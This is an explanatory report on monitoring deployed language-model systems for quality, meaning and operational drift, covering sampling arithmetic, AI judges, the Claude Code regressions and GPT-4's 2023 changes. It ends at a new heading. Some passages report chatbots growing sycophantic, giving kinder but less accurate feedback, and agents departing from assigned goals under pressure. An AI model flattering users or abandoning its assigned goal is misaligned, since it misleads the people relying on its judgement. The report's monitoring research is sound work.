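# Partial human review and AI checking of deployed AI systems for drift in quality, meaning and operation

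## Why people can review only part of what a deployed AI system produces

Organisations use AI systems to answer customers, prepare insurance paperwork and write software. Most of the newer systems are built on a large language model, a program that learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Once such a system is in use, somebody has to check whether its answers are still good enough. The obvious way is to have a competent person read them, but at high volume nobody can read them all. Many organisations therefore have people examine some of the outputs, or only those that triggered an alarm, and leave the rest to automated checks. This is called partial human review, or human-partially-in-the-loop. It is meant to catch when a system has become worse, or merely different, through updates, mistakes and changing use, which is a separate problem from containing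 a model that works against its overseers.

### What can change after release

A deployed system includes other parts besides its model. The operator writes a prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every question. The system may also look up documents and pass them to the model, call tools such as a database query or a refund function, and rely on ordinary software to connect these parts. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, treats the model as one component among several. The same is true of agents, which take a series of steps and use tools along the way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and its surrounding software together.

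The model, the prompts, the retrieved documents and the customers' questions can each change while the others stay the same. A supplier may replace the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that run agents and a survey of practitioners behind 86 deployed systems. It found that prompts and tests become so closely fitted to one model's behaviour that a newer, more capable model can break a working system. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. Prompts also change as operators add exceptions and policy rules, and 12% of the surveyed systems had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even when the model and prompt stay the same, the answers change when a new price list is added to the retrieved documents or a new group of customers asks questions the designers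 never expected.

A change that affects a system's output often triggers no error message. *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example from older predictive models in which someone upstream switches a measurement from feet to yards, and the model keeps making predictions from the wrong numbers.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, supplies an unusually well documented case. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the product around the model:

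- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, because long waits had made the screen look frozen. Users said they would rather have the better answers, and the company reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn. The assistant lost the record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users saw forgetfulness and odd choices of tool until the fix of April 10.
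- On April 16 it added a line to the prompt to shorten replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line came out on April 20.

People chose each of these edits without intending to make the assistant forgetful or have it write worse code. The bug passed human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and use by the company's own staff. Because the three changes reached different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a vague and inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first found hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic had access to every part of the system, while a business that rents a model from a supplier sees much less of it.

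Normal variation is itself a serious obstacle to review, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. An agent may therefore fail today at a task it completed yesterday even if nothing in the system has changed.

### What NIST found about monitoring

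In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, published a survey titled *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4). The survey defines monitoring as "any type of measurement", possibly continuous, of a system and the components it directly interacts with, after the system has entered at least partial working operation. This broad definition covers both a chart of response times and a person reading a few hundred answers.

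The authors began with 23 papers, from which they drafted a set of monitoring categories. They then held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although an appendix puts the total above 250.) Following citations and participants' suggestions, they enlarged the reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The result is six categories:

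- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure;
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality;
- security: whether attackers or misusers can exploit it;
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

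Partial human review belongs mostly to the first three. The borders between them are loose, as the authors concede: they list drift under functionality but output quality under human factors, so an assistant whose answers slowly deteriorate falls under both. (Drift is change over time, whether in the quality of outputs, in their meaning or in how well the system runs.)

Rao and colleagues record many barriers, of which the most basic may be the lack of ground truth, meaning a trusted record of the right answers. A team can assemble test questions with known answers before release, but users then ask new questions whose correct answers arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. Pan and colleagues met a team that learns of its insurance approval agent's mistakes through financial losses or delays to patients' care. Programming is an exception because teams can run code against tests.

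People could supply the missing answers, but workshop participants reported that human review does not keep up when a product gains users or locations quickly. They also mentioned the cost of putting a person in the loop and the difficulty of hiring qualified people. One participant asked how human annotation should interact with a model acting as a judge. The report leaves open how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring.

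This is stronger evidence of what practitioners find hard than of how common each difficulty is. The workshop remarks are near-verbatim notes from anonymous speakers, and the literature search stopped in June 2025. The evidence for the problem of scale, at least, does not depend on testimony.

### The reviewing load

If a customer-support assistant gives 50,000 answers a day and a reviewer needs three minutes to read and check each one, full review takes 2,500 hours a day. That requires about 417 reviewers, each working six productive hours. At one minute per answer, the operator still needs 139 reviewers, and one minute is not long to check a refund against the policy. Even three minutes is probably too short to check the work of an agent that has taken thirty steps. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 72% of practitioners named reducing hours of human work as a reason for building an agent,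 and employing so many reviewers would defeat that purpose.

Reading 300 answers takes 15 hours, which is work for two or three people. Those 300 are a sample, a small set of outputs from which the operator draws conclusions about all of them. If the operator picks the sample at random, its precision depends on how many answers it contains and hardly at all on how many it came from. A sample of 300 from 50,000 answers is almost as informative about the overall rate of faults as 300 from 5,000. Partial review is workable mainly because traffic can grow tenfold without requiring more reviewing.

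Reviewing a random sample measures the fault rate but does very little to stop faults. If 2% of the answers are faulty, meaning that a competent reviewer would reject them, the system produces 1,000 faulty answers a day. The sample will contain about six of them, and the other 994 or so will reach users without review.

A daily sample of 300 answers is also slow to reveal small changes in the rate of faulty answers. At a steady rate of 2%, the sample will contain between 2 and 11 faulty answers on roughly nineteen days out of twenty, varying by chance. If the rate rises to 3%, the expected daily count rises from six to nine, which is still within that range. Over a week, the 2,100 sampled answers would contain about 42 faulty ones at the old rate and 63 at the new, a difference that chance seldom produces. By then, the system has sent out about 3,500 more faulty answers than it would have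 at the old rate.

### How much a person does

The term "human in the loop" now covers very different amounts of human work. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematical study of what a procedure can calculate, to distinguish three kinds: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and a back-and-forth exchange between system and person. A more useful division for running a deployed system is by how many outputs a person sees and whether they see them in time to make a difference.

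At one extreme, a person approves each output before it takes effect. This is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, which *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a paper on testing agents, defines as direct intervention inside the decision cycle. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed had an agent that suggests repairs to live computer systems, and engineers carry them out. This gives the operator a chance to stop every fault, but requires people to review every output.

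A supervisor who watches the system and can step in is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". This takes far less human effort, but *ProofAgent Harness* notes that the supervisor depends on the automated part to present the right warnings and evidence. When a fault raises no warning, nothing prompts the supervisor to act.

In partial human review, unlike in supervision, people routinely read actual outputs, including, in a good design, some that raised no alarm. They usually read an answer after the user has received it, unless the operator holds back flagged answers until a person has seen them. Naveed and colleagues use the broader term "semi-automated monitoring" for any combination of automated steps and human involvement.

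Finally, an operator may have no one read the outputs. People still shape such a system by choosing its tests and scoring rules beforehand. *ProofAgent Harness* introduces the term "human-on-the-bridge" for an expert who makes these choices before an automated evaluation begins and does not read every response.

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could name more than one method, and 39% combined a judge with human checking. The 74% is easy to over-interpret because it includes end users who check the answers they receive, and because it comes from a small group drawn largely from the researchers' own professional networks in 2025. Also, 43% of the systems served only hundreds of users, few enough that a person may well be able to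 look at everything.

The interviews give more detail about larger volumes. Every team that used an AI judge paired it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the low-confidence responses, a step known as escalation, and the teams also read a random share of the high-confidence ones. This combination is less common in academic research. *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* (2024) found that 118 of 134 academic studies used only automated evaluation and 12 combined it with human evaluation, compared with 12 of 27 industry reports and similar unreviewed sources that used the combination.

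### Three sources of evidence and their errors

An operator who cannot read every output has three kinds of evidence about them. Automated tests check outputs with ordinary code. A judge is a model that scores outputs or marks them pass or fail against written criteria. A human label is a person's verdict on one output. Operators measure the judge against human labels, although reviewers also make mistakes.

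Anthropic compares grading by code, by an AI judge and by human experts. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable. It can check the database to see whether a flight reservation exists, whereas someone reading the conversation would see only the agent's claim to have booked it. But code rejects valid answers that its author did not foresee. In one airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that led to a better solution for the customer, but it failed the test as written. An AI judge can assess open-ended answers, such as whether a reply explained a refund clearly. It costs more than code, its scores vary from run to run, and it needs calibration against human graders. Expert human judgement is the standard for the other two methods, but it is slow and expensive.

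Any check that sorts outputs into good and bad can produce false alarms, where it flags good outputs, and missed faults, where it passes bad ones. How much either error matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are faulty.

Suppose again that 2% of the 50,000 daily answers are faulty, and that an automated check flags 90% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Each day, the check catches 900 faulty answers and misses 100. It also flags 2,450 good answers, because most of the answers it checks are good. Only 27% of the 3,350 flagged answers are faulty, and reading all 3,350 would occupy 28 reviewers.

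If the system improves until only 0.2% of its answers are faulty, the same check catches 90 faults and raises 2,495 false alarms, so a reviewer reads about 28 good answers for every bad one flagged. The check is as accurate as before, but each alarm is much less likely to indicate a real fault because faults are rarer.

In the 2% case, the check misses 100 faults among the 46,650 answers that raise no alarm, or about one in 467. Reviewers who read only the answers that raise alarms will never see these faults. If the check starts to miss more faults, the number of alarms falls, which looks like an improvement on a chart of alarms.

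## What quality, semantic and operability drift mean

Suppose a support assistant's average score falls from 90% to 85% in a month. The model may be giving worse answers, customers may be asking harder questions, or the company may have changed its returns policy without updating the assistant. Each cause needs a different fix, but writers on monitoring call all of them "drift".

They also disagree about what "drift" covers. *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes drift to real-world inputs that no longer resemble the data the model learned from, which degrades its performance. The three edits that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 would not count under this definition, because Anthropic changed the product while users' requests stayed much the same. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) starts with the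 update instead. It uses the term "update opacity" for a situation in which expert users cannot explain why a system now gives a different output for the same input.

### Three kinds of change in the system

Quality, semantic and operability drift are changes in the monitored system, which consists of the model and its accompanying parts. Data drift and concept drift happen outside the system.

| Term | What stays fixed | What changes |
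|---|---|---|
| Quality drift | the inputs and the standard for a good answer | how well the outputs meet that standard |
| Semantic drift | the inputs | what the outputs mean or assert, whether or not they get worse |
| Operability drift | the inputs and the intended conditions of use | whether people and programs can run and use the system: valid formats, working tool calls, response time, cost, refusals |
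| Data drift | the system and the standard | the inputs |
| Concept drift | the inputs and the system | the right answer |

"Fixed inputs" can mean identical questions or merely comparable ones, such as two months of questions about late parcels. Quality drift also needs a standard that somebody has written down or stored as examples. If the standard moves along with the answers, nobody can tell whether they got worse. (Reviewers' own standards do move, a problem known as criteria drift.)

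Semantic drift is a change in what an answer tells the user. "You have 30 days to return it" and "Returns close after 30 days" mean the same thing despite their different wording. If the assistant starts sending customers to a web form instead of a phone line, the meaning has changed, even if both work equally well.

A web search for the exact phrase "operability drift" found no established definition, so this report uses the working definition in the table. The closest related term is *Drift detectability*, an entry in arc42's catalogue of software qualities. It covers how well a system can detect and report deviations from an expected baseline, so it describes the monitoring and does not specify what kind of thing has deviated.

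A separate category helps an operator looking for a cause, who needs to know which measurement moved. It is also useful because format and speed are much easier to check than meaning. A release decision can do without it, since one failed measurement is enough to stop a release. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a single "acceptance region", where a configuration of the system passes only if every measurement, including accuracy, response time and cost, stays within its threshold.

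One event can count as more than one kind of drift. If an assistant starts refusing ordinary questions about pets, users cannot use it as intended. If the operator's standard requires an answer to every legitimate question, the operator will also record a loss of quality.

Drift in any of these senses requires the pattern of answers to change by more than it does when an unchanged system is run repeatedly. A single changed answer is not enough, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" more loosely, for the variation among repeated runs of two models under ordinary conditions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats such variation as the noise against which to measure drift. His "null test" compares two samples of answers from the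 same model, and the difference should be zero.

### Changed inputs and changed right answers

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, uses notation from the older literature on predictive models: X for the inputs, Y for the right answer and Ŷ for the model's prediction. A change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, is feature drift, which this report calls data drift. A change in P(Y | X), the distribution of right answers for given inputs, is concept drift. The review also lists prediction drift, a change in P(Ŷ). This resembles semantic drift, but it can result from a change in the inputs alone, whereas semantic drift is a change in the answers to similar inputs.

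"Concept drift" also has a wider meaning. The survey *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) defines it as any change in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and answers. That definition includes a change in the inputs alone, so it does not distinguish a new kind of customer from a new refund policy. The narrower meaning is more useful for finding a cause.

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker et al., 2025) gives the example of Zillow, the American property company. When market conditions changed, the right price for the same house changed too, but nobody adjusted the algorithm that priced houses for Zillow to buy. It overestimated their value, and the company noticed late. Zillow lost $304 million and closed the system in November 2021.

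An average score mixes all these causes. If questions are grouped by kind, the overall average is the sum of w × q over all kinds, where w is a kind's share of the traffic and q is the average score of the answers to it. Data drift changes w. A change in the system changes q. Concept drift also changes q once the scoring follows the new right answer, even though the system's answers stay the same. Judge drift, where the judge scores the same answers differently, changes the measured q as well.

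Statistical alarms on the inputs do not show why the data changed or how to respond. Leest and colleagues imagine a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Its data suddenly shows fewer page visits by younger users, which sets off a drift alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers could have skewed the traffic harmlessly, a competitor's sale could have changed how younger people shop, or a silent change in the data format could have corrupted the records. The alert is the same in all three cases, but the engineer should wait in the first, retrain the model in the second and repair the pipeline in the third.

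### Other meanings of "semantic drift"

Several papers use "semantic drift" for a change within a single text. *Know When To Stop* (2024) measures how separate the correct and incorrect facts are in a generated paragraph. Several variants of Meta's Llama 2 models tended to begin with correct facts, then wander off topic and state false ones. A system could do this in every long answer and be unchanged a year later, in which case it would not have drifted in the sense used here.

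In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) describes an agent as drifting when its outputs move away from the original intent of a task over many interactions. His example is a financial analysis agent that gradually shifts its emphasis from risks to opportunities. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) uses "drift" for the difference between a model's answers to two wordings of the same request, which can occur without any time passing.

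*Small Edits, Big Consequences*, a 2025 study, shows why it matters to separate meaning from wording. Researchers altered programming prompts step by step and measured how far each explanation moved from the original using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. At a distance of 0.30, a reader already notices that the explanation sounds different. Yet in more than half of the cases with that much change, the code still passed the original tests. An operator who raised an alarm at every such distance would often be reacting to a new description of the same program.

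### Five cases

A coding assistant has always returned bare Python, which another program runs. After an update, it returns equally good code inside the marks that format a code block on a web page, and the receiving program fails. This is operability drift, and a test that runs the output exactly as delivered detects it on the first attempt. A human reviewer sees a tidy block of code on the screen and passes it, as does an AI judge told to assess the logic.

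GPT-4 did almost exactly this in 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested it on 50 easy programming exercises from LeetCode. In March, 52% of its answers passed the site's automatic tests as delivered, and in June only 10% did. With the text around the code removed, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed. The code had apparently improved, but another program could use far fewer of the answers as delivered. The improvement is less certain than the decline, since it amounts to 35 correct exercises instead of 26.

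**A "refund" that becomes store credit.** In May, the assistant promises a customer a refund within five days, meaning money back on her card. In July, it makes the same promise, but the instructions that follow now lead to a balance she can spend only in the shop, perhaps because somebody added a page about a promotion to the retrieved documents. This is semantic drift. The operator can detect it by sending the same question at intervals and comparing what the customer would actually receive. The company's accounts may also show fewer card repayments for each return. Checks of format and speed miss the change, as does a count of answers containing the word "refund". A judge that scores clarity and politeness probably misses it too.

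If the policy promises money back, the July answers are also wrong, so quality has fallen. If it allows either form of repayment, the answers still meet the standard, but customers get something different from what they got in May, and a quality score alone would not show the change.

**More flattery and better ratings.** Users of a writing assistant rate it higher each month, while its comments on their drafts become steadily kinder and less accurate. If the standard requires the assistant to name a draft's main weakness, this is downward quality drift. It is also semantic drift, because the same weak essay now receives a different verdict. The operator could detect the change by submitting drafts with known weaknesses at intervals and having a reviewer or judge check whether the comments mention them. Format checks would miss it. User ratings would be a poor standard here, because an operator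 relying on them would have to conclude that quality had risen.

Constant flattery is a different problem from drift. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond in long conversations, found that ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn in its chat interface. That rate would count as drift only if it changed.

An assistant's average score can fall because customers ask harder questions, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose 80% of customers ask where their order is and 20% dispute a bill, and the assistant scores 95% on the order questions and 70% on the disputes. The average is 90%. If disputes grow to 40% of the traffic, the average falls to 85%, although the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before. This change in the inputs is called data drift. It shows up in a count of questions by topic and in any statistical comparison of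 this month's inputs with last month's. The score for each kind of question stays level, as does the quality of answers to a fixed set of test questions. The operator may still want to act, because more customers now get poor answers, but reverting the last update would not help.

The company shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the assistant, which keeps offering 30. This is concept drift. Comparing the assistant's answers over time doesn't reveal the problem because the answers haven't changed, and a judge with the old policy in its criteria will pass them all. The fault is discovered when a reviewer who has read the new policy checks the answers, or when the company refuses a customer's return on day 20. When the operator updates the judge's criteria, the score drops suddenly, as if the assistant had just broken. Rescoring last month's answers under the new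 criteria shows that the fault is older, because those answers fail too. Alenezi's formal account covers this case, since it requires the system to lie within the acceptance region at every moment and allows both the system and the specification to change over time.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023 many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse. OpenAI offered versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dated March and June of that year, and Chen and colleagues put the same questions to all four. They tested eight tasks, with the randomness of the answers set low. For each task they chose one main measure, and they also recorded the length of the answers and how often the two versions of a model disagreed. Apart from the coding exercises, the main results for GPT-4 were these (the last column applies the definitions above):

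| Task | Measure | March | June | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | quality, worse |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | quality, worse |
| Medical licensing exam | correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | quality, slightly worse |
| Questions it should not answer | answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | quality, better |
| Opinion survey | answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% | operability, more refusals |
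| Multi-step questions through a search agent | exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | partly operability, better |

The search agent required replies in a particular format. In one example the March version found the right answer, but the agent discarded it because the format was wrong.

The prompt for the number questions asked the model to reason step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version mostly answered yes or no, in about four characters. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, so two models from the same supplier drifted in opposite directions on the same task over the same three months.

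The opinion survey gives the best example of semantic drift in the study. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both months, but 27% of its opinions changed. Running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so the change between versions was much larger than the noise. An accuracy test could not have found this change, because the survey questions have no correct answers. Average accuracy can also hide changes on questions that do have correct answers. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

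Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study showed changed behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, an expensive stage that developers do not repeat for each update. They do repeat fine-tuning, which is cheaper and affects which capabilities appear in response to a given prompt. The first version of the study, which Narayanan and Kapoor were criticising, used only prime numbers in its mathematics test. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test of only primes, that change looks like a collapse in capability. They also objected that the coding test penalised extra text without checking the code.

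The figures above come from the revised version of the paper, which added 500 composite numbers and a test of the cleaned-up code. The critics were right about the code. They were also right about the June model's results on numbers, since it labeled 99.7% of them composite, and giving the same answer every time would score about 50% on an evenly split set. But the March model scored 84%, which it could not have done by always answering "prime".

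The choice of composite numbers probably explains the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed all numbers with factors that small, to rule out shortcuts like checking the last digit. So the March version could apparently recognise composites with small factors but had no real method for the rest, while the June version gave the same answer for nearly every number.

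The distinction between behaviour and capability affects how an operator repairs drift, but not whether drift has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out, and rewriting a prompt is much easier than replacing a model. They accepted that an application can break when the model beneath it changes its behaviour, and that users may experience this as a loss of capability. Quality, semantic and operability drift are all defined by outputs, so an operator can establish that they have occurred without knowing what the model could have done with another prompt.

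### Newer studies of models in service

The 2023 study compared versions with different dates in their names. Later work has found changes where the user saw no new version. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) ran five chatbot configurations through their consumer interfaces twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, producing 16,500 judgements. The results concern meaning rather than quality, because nobody has the correct scores.

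Scores changed little for most of the month. On a scale from −5 to +5, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for the Claude and Gemini configurations. For all five configurations, runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list of items each day. Runs 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than runs one day apart, except for Mistral's chatbot.

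Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that left little or no trace on the screen. Mistral's system changed in mid-month, and its scores stayed different afterwards. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January 2026, and its judgements differed on exactly those days. Claude Opus 5 answered markedly more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. A business that rents a model through a programming interface may see fewer such changes than a person using a chat window, so these findings don't show how often a business would see them. In a longer series that Vasilyev cites, Cen and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 American election season. They also found abrupt changes, some of which matched no known update, along with gradual drift.

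Models accessed through programming interfaces can also drift. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares its own tests of ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 with August results from SpiralBench, a test of chatbot behaviour. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Different people ran the two tests, so differences in procedure might explain the change, but GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes that less likely.

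An average can conceal this kind of change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a hosted model's bias halved while a related component stayed exactly the same, although the model's name had not changed. In the same period, the model began refusing two veterinary questions. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a reversal in GPT-4o as an evaluator between May and June 2026, again under one dated model name. The paper attributes the reversal to a silent update, but this is an inference.

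The evidence on operability is more limited. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several Claude versions by hand and found that some broke format rules. Some added explanations to answers that should have contained only code, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but with so few runs, ordinary variation would explain the difference just as well.

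Kaplan's study suggests that tests of outputs can entirely miss drift in what he calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. To produce drift of known strength, he trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice until well over three quarters of the training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, so the study cannot show how common it is, but it does show that an operator who turns reasoning down to save time or money may be deploying an untested system.

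### Drift in agents

With agents, "drift" usually means change during a single run or session. The largest figures come from Rath, who reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in agents that had drifted. His 847 workflows and their labels for correct answers are simulated, so the comparison is not evidence of how often deployed agents deteriorate.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 long sessions, mostly programming, that 29 people donated from their work with Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming assistant. The researchers copied a session at various points, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language the model likes best, and then discarded the copy, so the original session was undisturbed. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. In a fresh chat, a model might reply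 that it has no preferences; after hours of debugging, it might name Python. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how closely they kept to the usual manner of an assistant.

This shift was often present at the earliest point measured and did not build up steadily. In chats without tools, the session history made models break format rules and write much longer answers. But when models continued the original task, their tool calls became more accurate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the useful context the models still had. The model never changed in these tests, so if users began to work in longer sessions, an operator could see more format errors because of data drift, without any update.

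Other researchers have tested real models on artificial tasks. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested tended to depart further from its assigned goal when the task was long, required adaptation and included adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent agents in a stock-trading simulation, where they had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. They mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but often strayed when given the record of a weaker agent that had already done so. That could matter wherever one model picks up another's unfinished work, though the evidence comes from a simulation.

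None of these agent studies follows one deployed agent through months of ordinary use. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) offers a drift detector for agents in production but tested it on synthetic prompts. The paper acknowledges that it does not yet include a study over time on real users' records, partly because the tool is still used only by its developers and in a small private deployment.

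## Automated tests that detect a change in behaviour

Ordinary code can examine all 50,000 of a support assistant's daily answers at almost no cost, without a judge or human labels. It can detect that answers have become longer or slower, or that another program can no longer read them. With some statistics, it can also detect that their meaning has shifted.

### Format, tools, refusals, length, time and cost

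Most of the evidence for operability drift is already in a system's logs. Naveed and colleagues list operations and infrastructure among the four main aspects that teams monitor, alongside data, model behaviour and responsible use. For a system built on a language model, the usual checks are these:

| Check | What the code records | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format | the share of replies that the receiving program can read and that contain every required field | a valid refund form with the wrong amount |
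| Tool calls | the share of calls that the tool accepts and completes | a successful lookup of the wrong customer |
| Refusals | the share of replies that decline the request, often found by matching stock phrases | a refusal in new wording |
| Length | words or tokens per reply | a wrong answer of normal length |
| Response time | seconds until the reply starts and until it ends | a fast reply that skipped a necessary lookup |
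| Cost | tokens, tool fees and repeated attempts per task | a cheap task that the agent abandoned halfway |

A format check has to run on the exact text that the next program receives, because cleaning it up first would hide faults such as the extra marks around GPT-4's code in June 2023. A length check is crude, but it would have caught another change reported in the same study, when the model mostly stopped showing its reasoning on number questions.

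Retries can hide a fault in the tool calls. Suppose the surrounding software retries each failed call once. If the success rate of a single attempt falls from 99% to 90%, the share of calls that eventually succeed falls only from 99.99% to 99%, assuming the two attempts fail independently. The operator should count first attempts separately. Averages can also hide slow replies. If 99 replies take two seconds and one takes a minute, the average is only 2.6 seconds, so it is better to track the slowest 1% as well.

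Because code checks every output, chance has little effect on these counts. If an assistant receives 50,000 requests a day and refuses 1% of them, it will refuse about 500, give or take 44 on most days. If the rate rises to 1.2%, it will refuse about 600, which is far outside that range.

The same precision can also produce too many alerts. Customers on a Monday differ from customers on a Saturday by more than chance, and many such differences will be statistically significant in a test on 50,000 answers. Leest and colleagues found practitioners complaining that tests comparing two samples raise too many alerts when they don't account for normal variation. Comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays helps, as does setting a minimum size of change for an alert.

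### Comparing the meaning of two periods

None of these checks would detect that an assistant had started sending customers to a web form instead of a phone line. An operator can look for changes in meaning by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and comparing the embeddings from two periods. A two-sample test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

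A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, a function k that gives a high value to two similar answers and a low value to two dissimilar ones. If x and x′ are answers from the first period, y and y′ are answers from the second, and E stands for the average over all such pairs, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

This is the similarity of answers within each period minus their similarity across the two periods. If nothing has changed, answers from different periods are as similar as answers from the same period, so the result is close to zero.

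Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Two answers from May have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two from July have (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The kernel in this example multiplies the matching numbers of two embeddings and adds the results. The two May answers have a similarity of 0.8, and so do the two July answers. The four pairs of one May answer and one July answer have similarities of 0.6, 0, 0.96 and 0.6, which average 0.54. The MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.52.

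To find out whether 0.52 is large, the operator can use a permutation test, which shuffles the dates of the answers and recalculates the value. There are three ways to divide four answers into two pairs, and the other two give −0.44 and −0.08 (an estimate from a small sample can fall below zero). The real division gives the largest value, but it would do so one time in three by chance alone, so four answers are too few to show a change. With ten answers from each month there are 92,378 possible divisions, and a real value among the top few would be strong evidence of a change.

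The kernel in the example only compares the average embedding of each period. If half the July answers had moved one way and half the opposite way, the shifts would cancel out in the average and the MMD would stay near zero. Kernels whose value falls as two answers get further apart can also detect that kind of change, though they may need more data.

A more serious weakness is that many embedding models will place "You can return opened items" and "You cannot return opened items" close together, because they share a topic and nearly all their words. They will do the same with two long answers that differ only in whether the customer has 30 days or 14. That one word or figure may be all that matters to the customer. The operator can easily test how badly a particular model handles such pairs by writing fifty of them and checking whether their distances exceed those between harmless rewordings.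 Code can also extract every date, amount and time limit from the answers and count these directly.

Changes that affect few answers are also hard to detect. If only 2% of answers move, the average embedding moves 2% as far as it would if every answer had moved. MMD² is a squared distance, so it is 0.04% as large. An operator who first groups answers by topic is much more likely to detect a change that affects only answers about refunds.

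### Sending the same questions again

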